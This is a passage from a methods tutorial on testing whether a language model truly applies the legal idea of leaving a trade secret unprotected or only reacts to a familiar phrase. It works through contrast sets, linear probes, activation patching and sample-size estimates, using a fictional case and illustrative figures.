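| Detects the usual phrase | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Detects both careless phrases | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Applies the concept | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Illustrative model | 98% | 86% | 78% | 98% | 90% | 65% |

Every passage contains one careless description and one safe one, so a longer list of keywords doesn't help. A detector that matches both careless phrases returns "yes" for every passage.

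The last column is what Gardner and colleagues call consistency, and it can be much lower than accuracy. A model that judged statements about pairs of photographs was right on 76.4% of the original items and 61.1% of the edited ones, but it got every version right in only 30.1% of the sets.

Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets can reveal a failure but can't confirm an ability, because no set covers every possible variation. A model that passes has avoided the shortcuts this design tests for, but it may be using others.

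### Step 4: Train a probe on A and D, then test it on B against C

With an open model, researchers can record the activation at the last token of the closing sentence. By then the model has processed both descriptions, and the nearest words are the same in every passage. Researchers can then train a linear probe to separate A from D on 40 sets, choose the layer using only A and D from another 20, and test whether the probe ranks B above C on the remaining 40.

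In A and D the usual phrase and the legal fact always agree, so the probe can learn either. They conflict in B and C, where a probe that has learned the phrase will have an AUC near 0 and one that has learned the fact will have an AUC near 1.

However, an AUC near 0 doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, because a probe favours directions in which activations vary a lot. As Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, training usually penalises large weights, and a probe can use smaller weights along those directions.

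For example, suppose the phrase moves the activation by +5 or −5 along one direction, and the fact moves it by +1 or −1 along another. The smallest weights that give A a score of 1 and D a score of −1 are 5/26 for the phrase and 1/26 for the fact. The scores for the other two passages are then

$$C:\ \frac{5\times 5-1\times 1}{26}\approx 0.92 \qquad\qquad B:\ \frac{-5\times 5+1\times 1}{26}\approx -0.92$$

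The probe always ranks C above B, although the activations encode the fact perfectly.

Holstege and colleagues recommend whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and removes correlations between directions. This makes a probe less likely to follow a cue just because it is prominent. In their simulated data, though, the cue and the right answer disagreed in 10% of the training examples, which gave the probe some evidence against the cue. The probe has no such evidence in A and D, where the cue and the right answer always agree. If whitening made the probe weight the phrase and the fact equally, their effects would cancel out in B and C, and the AUC would be about 0.5.

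The researcher should therefore train a second probe on all four kinds of passage and test it on B against C from new sets. If the first probe scores near 0 and the second near 1, the concept is readable from the activations, but the first probe learned the phrase instead. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports a similar pattern. When restricted to 8 to 15 well-chosen components of the activations, a deception probe transferred to new texts almost as well as a probe trained on those texts. Choosing the components required labels from the new texts.

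Results are likely to fall between the two. In Choo and colleagues' study, the probes got all three properties of a request right 92% to 95% of the time on ordinary requests and 58% to 62% of the time on misleading ones. The accuracy of predictions based on word counts fell from 83% to 39%. The probes had learned something beyond vocabulary, but misleading wording still lowered their accuracy.

### Step 5: Copy activations into D

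A researcher can patch the activations of B's closing sentence into a run on D and ask the model whether Norvale left its formula unprotected. If the copied activations carry that fact, the answer should change from no to yes. The answer should stay no when the activations come from C, which contains the usual phrase but not the fact.

In the second test, it matters where the activations are copied. C and D both begin "Norvale Coatings kept its paint formula in a locked safe." A model that processes text from left to right has identical activations for that sentence in both passages, so copying them would change nothing, even in a pure keyword detector. By the closing sentence, the model has processed the misleading phrase in C.

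The reasoning behind this step comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm accurately describes what happens inside a network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. An algorithm could check whether each pair matches, then compare the two results. Given two triangles followed by a triangle and a square, it outputs no. If we replace its first result with "different", it outputs yes. A network that works the same way should also switch to yes when we copy in the corresponding activations from a run in which the first pair differed.

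Here there are two rival algorithms. One stores whether the plaintiff left its document unprotected, and the other stores whether the usual phrase occurs. They predict these answers for D:

| Source of the copied activations | Stores the fact | Stores the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no |
| C | no | yes |

Geiger and colleagues measure the fit between an algorithm and a network by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which both give the same output:

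$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\text{network's answer after swap } i=\text{algorithm's answer after swap } i]$$

An average over all possible swaps would be misleading. There are 12 ways to copy from one of the four passages into another, and a network that stores only the phrase would still match the fact algorithm on the six that copy from A or D. Swaps from B and from C therefore need separate scores.

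Researchers sometimes train a transformation to locate a variable in the activations before swapping it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this can make the test meaningless. With a flexible enough transformation, they reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The researcher should therefore copy the activations unchanged, choose the layer on the practice sets, and repeat the procedure on a copy of the model with random weights.

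A whole activation also carries much else about B, including what Teller did. A more specific swap changes only the part along the direction $w$ of the second probe from step 4:

$$h'=h_D+\frac{w\cdot h_B-w\cdot h_D}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

The probe now gives the same score as for B, and the part of the activation orthogonal to $w$ stays as it was in D. If copying the whole activation changes the answer but this swap doesn't, the model may not use what the probe measures.

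A further control is to copy activations from the D passage of another set. The answer should stay no. If it often changes, the copying itself is disturbing the model.

### Step 6: Ask a question that depends on the concept

If a model represents a legal concept, that representation should affect its answers about every consequence the law attaches to the concept. To test this, the experimenter can copy the same activations from B into D again and ask about other consequences. The invented charge in the third row tests a consequence the model can't have memorised.

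| Question about D | Before copying | If the copy carries "unprotected" | If it only favours "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Norvale leave its formula unprotected? | no | yes | yes |
| Did Norvale take reasonable steps to keep it secret? | yes | no | yes |
| A company that leaves its own secret unprotected pays a $200 charge. What does Norvale pay? | $0 | $200 | $0 |

The closing sentence comes before the question, so its activations can't contain the answer. If copying them has no effect, the model may be using "locked safe" directly from the earlier text. The researcher can then include the question's tokens in the swap, but these may already contain an answer, so the reversed question in the second row is essential.

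Even if all three answers change, the copied activations might encode the particular fact that anyone could read the formula, from which the model derives the legal conclusion later. A researcher can test this by copying activations from a set with a different kind of carelessness, such as letting visitors walk around unescorted, and adding a question about where Norvale kept its formula. If the legal answers change but the answer about location is still "in a locked safe", the copied activations work more like a legal category than a particular fact.

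### How to read the results

Each cell with two values gives them in the order of its column heading. All numbers are illustrative.

| Correct: A and D / B and C | AUC on B against C: trained on A and D / on all four | Answer to D changes: copy from B / from C | "Reasonable steps" changes with B? | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% / 96% | 0.95 / 0.98 | 90% / 3% | yes | The model represents the concept and uses it for these questions |
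| 98% / 4% | 0.03 / 0.55 | 4% / 88% | no | The usual phrase determines the answer |
| 97% / 15% | 0.10 / 0.97 | 6% / 80% | no | The concept is readable but unused, and the phrase determines the answer |
| 98% / 96% | 0.05 / 0.98 | 88% / 4% | yes | The model uses the concept, but the first probe learned the phrase |
| 98% / 95% | 0.94 / 0.98 | 5% / 3% | no | The answers follow the facts, but the model uses information from elsewhere |
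| 97% / 94% | 0.93 / 0.97 | 87% / 4% | no | The copied state affects one question but doesn't act as a link to other consequences |
| 98% / 96% | 0.95 / 0.98 | 85% / 82% | yes | Copying probably disturbs the model, so the swaps are uninformative |

Choo and colleagues report something like the third row. When they gave the models four worked examples and asked them to classify ordinary requests, the models got all three properties right only 54% to 69% of the time, well below the probes' accuracy. But the probes had learned from 1,600 labelled requests, so some of the gap may come from the difference in the number of examples. Choo and colleagues also didn't intervene on the activations, so the models might still use the information when carrying out a request. A gap would be easier to interpret in the legal experiment, because the model answers a plain question about the plaintiff instead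 of applying an unfamiliar classification.

### How many sets, and how many runs?

The four passages in a set tell the same story, so 400 passages are not 400 independent tests. Choo and colleagues dealt with this by keeping related requests together when estimating uncertainty. Here, the researcher would draw 100 whole sets at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. They would do this 10,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results shows how uncertain the score is.

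A hundred sets are enough to tell a keyword detector from a system that applies the concept, but not to compare two good models. If a model gets 80% of the sets fully right, the uncertainty is about 8 percentage points either way. Even a perfect score wouldn't rule out a true failure rate of 3%, because a model with that rate would make no errors on 100 sets about 5% of the time. For the probe, 40 test sets give an uncertainty of about 0.13 around an AUC of 0.5.

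Running every passage several times reduces the random variation in a model's answers, but it can't replace more sets. With $n$ sets and $m$ runs of each, the standard error of the average score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{sets}}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{runs}}^2}{nm}}$$

where the first variance describes how much the sets differ in difficulty and the second how much the score varies between runs. If these are 0.04 and 0.12, the standard error for 100 sets is 4 points with one run, 2.3 with ten and 2.0 with a hundred. Ten runs are therefore plenty, and any further effort should go into writing more sets. With an open model, the researcher can compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly and doesn't need repeated runs, unless the model reasons in writing before it answers.

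### What can researchers test in a closed model?

Steps 4 and 5 require access to activations, which the developers of closed models usually don't provide. Steps 1 to 3 need only the model's answers. Researchers can also ask the questions from step 6 without copying activations, to check whether the answers are consistent. For example, a model is not applying the two ideas consistently if it answers that Norvale left its formula unprotected and also that Norvale took reasonable steps.

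They can also ask about Teller. The right answers are then no for A and B and yes for C and D, but a model that responds only to the presence of a phrase will give the same answers for both companies. Since developers may update a closed model, it is best to record the version and run all the questions within a short period.

Good results would not show how the model produces its answers. Running steps 4 and 5 on an open model with the same scores would not show this either, because the two models could reach those scores in different ways.
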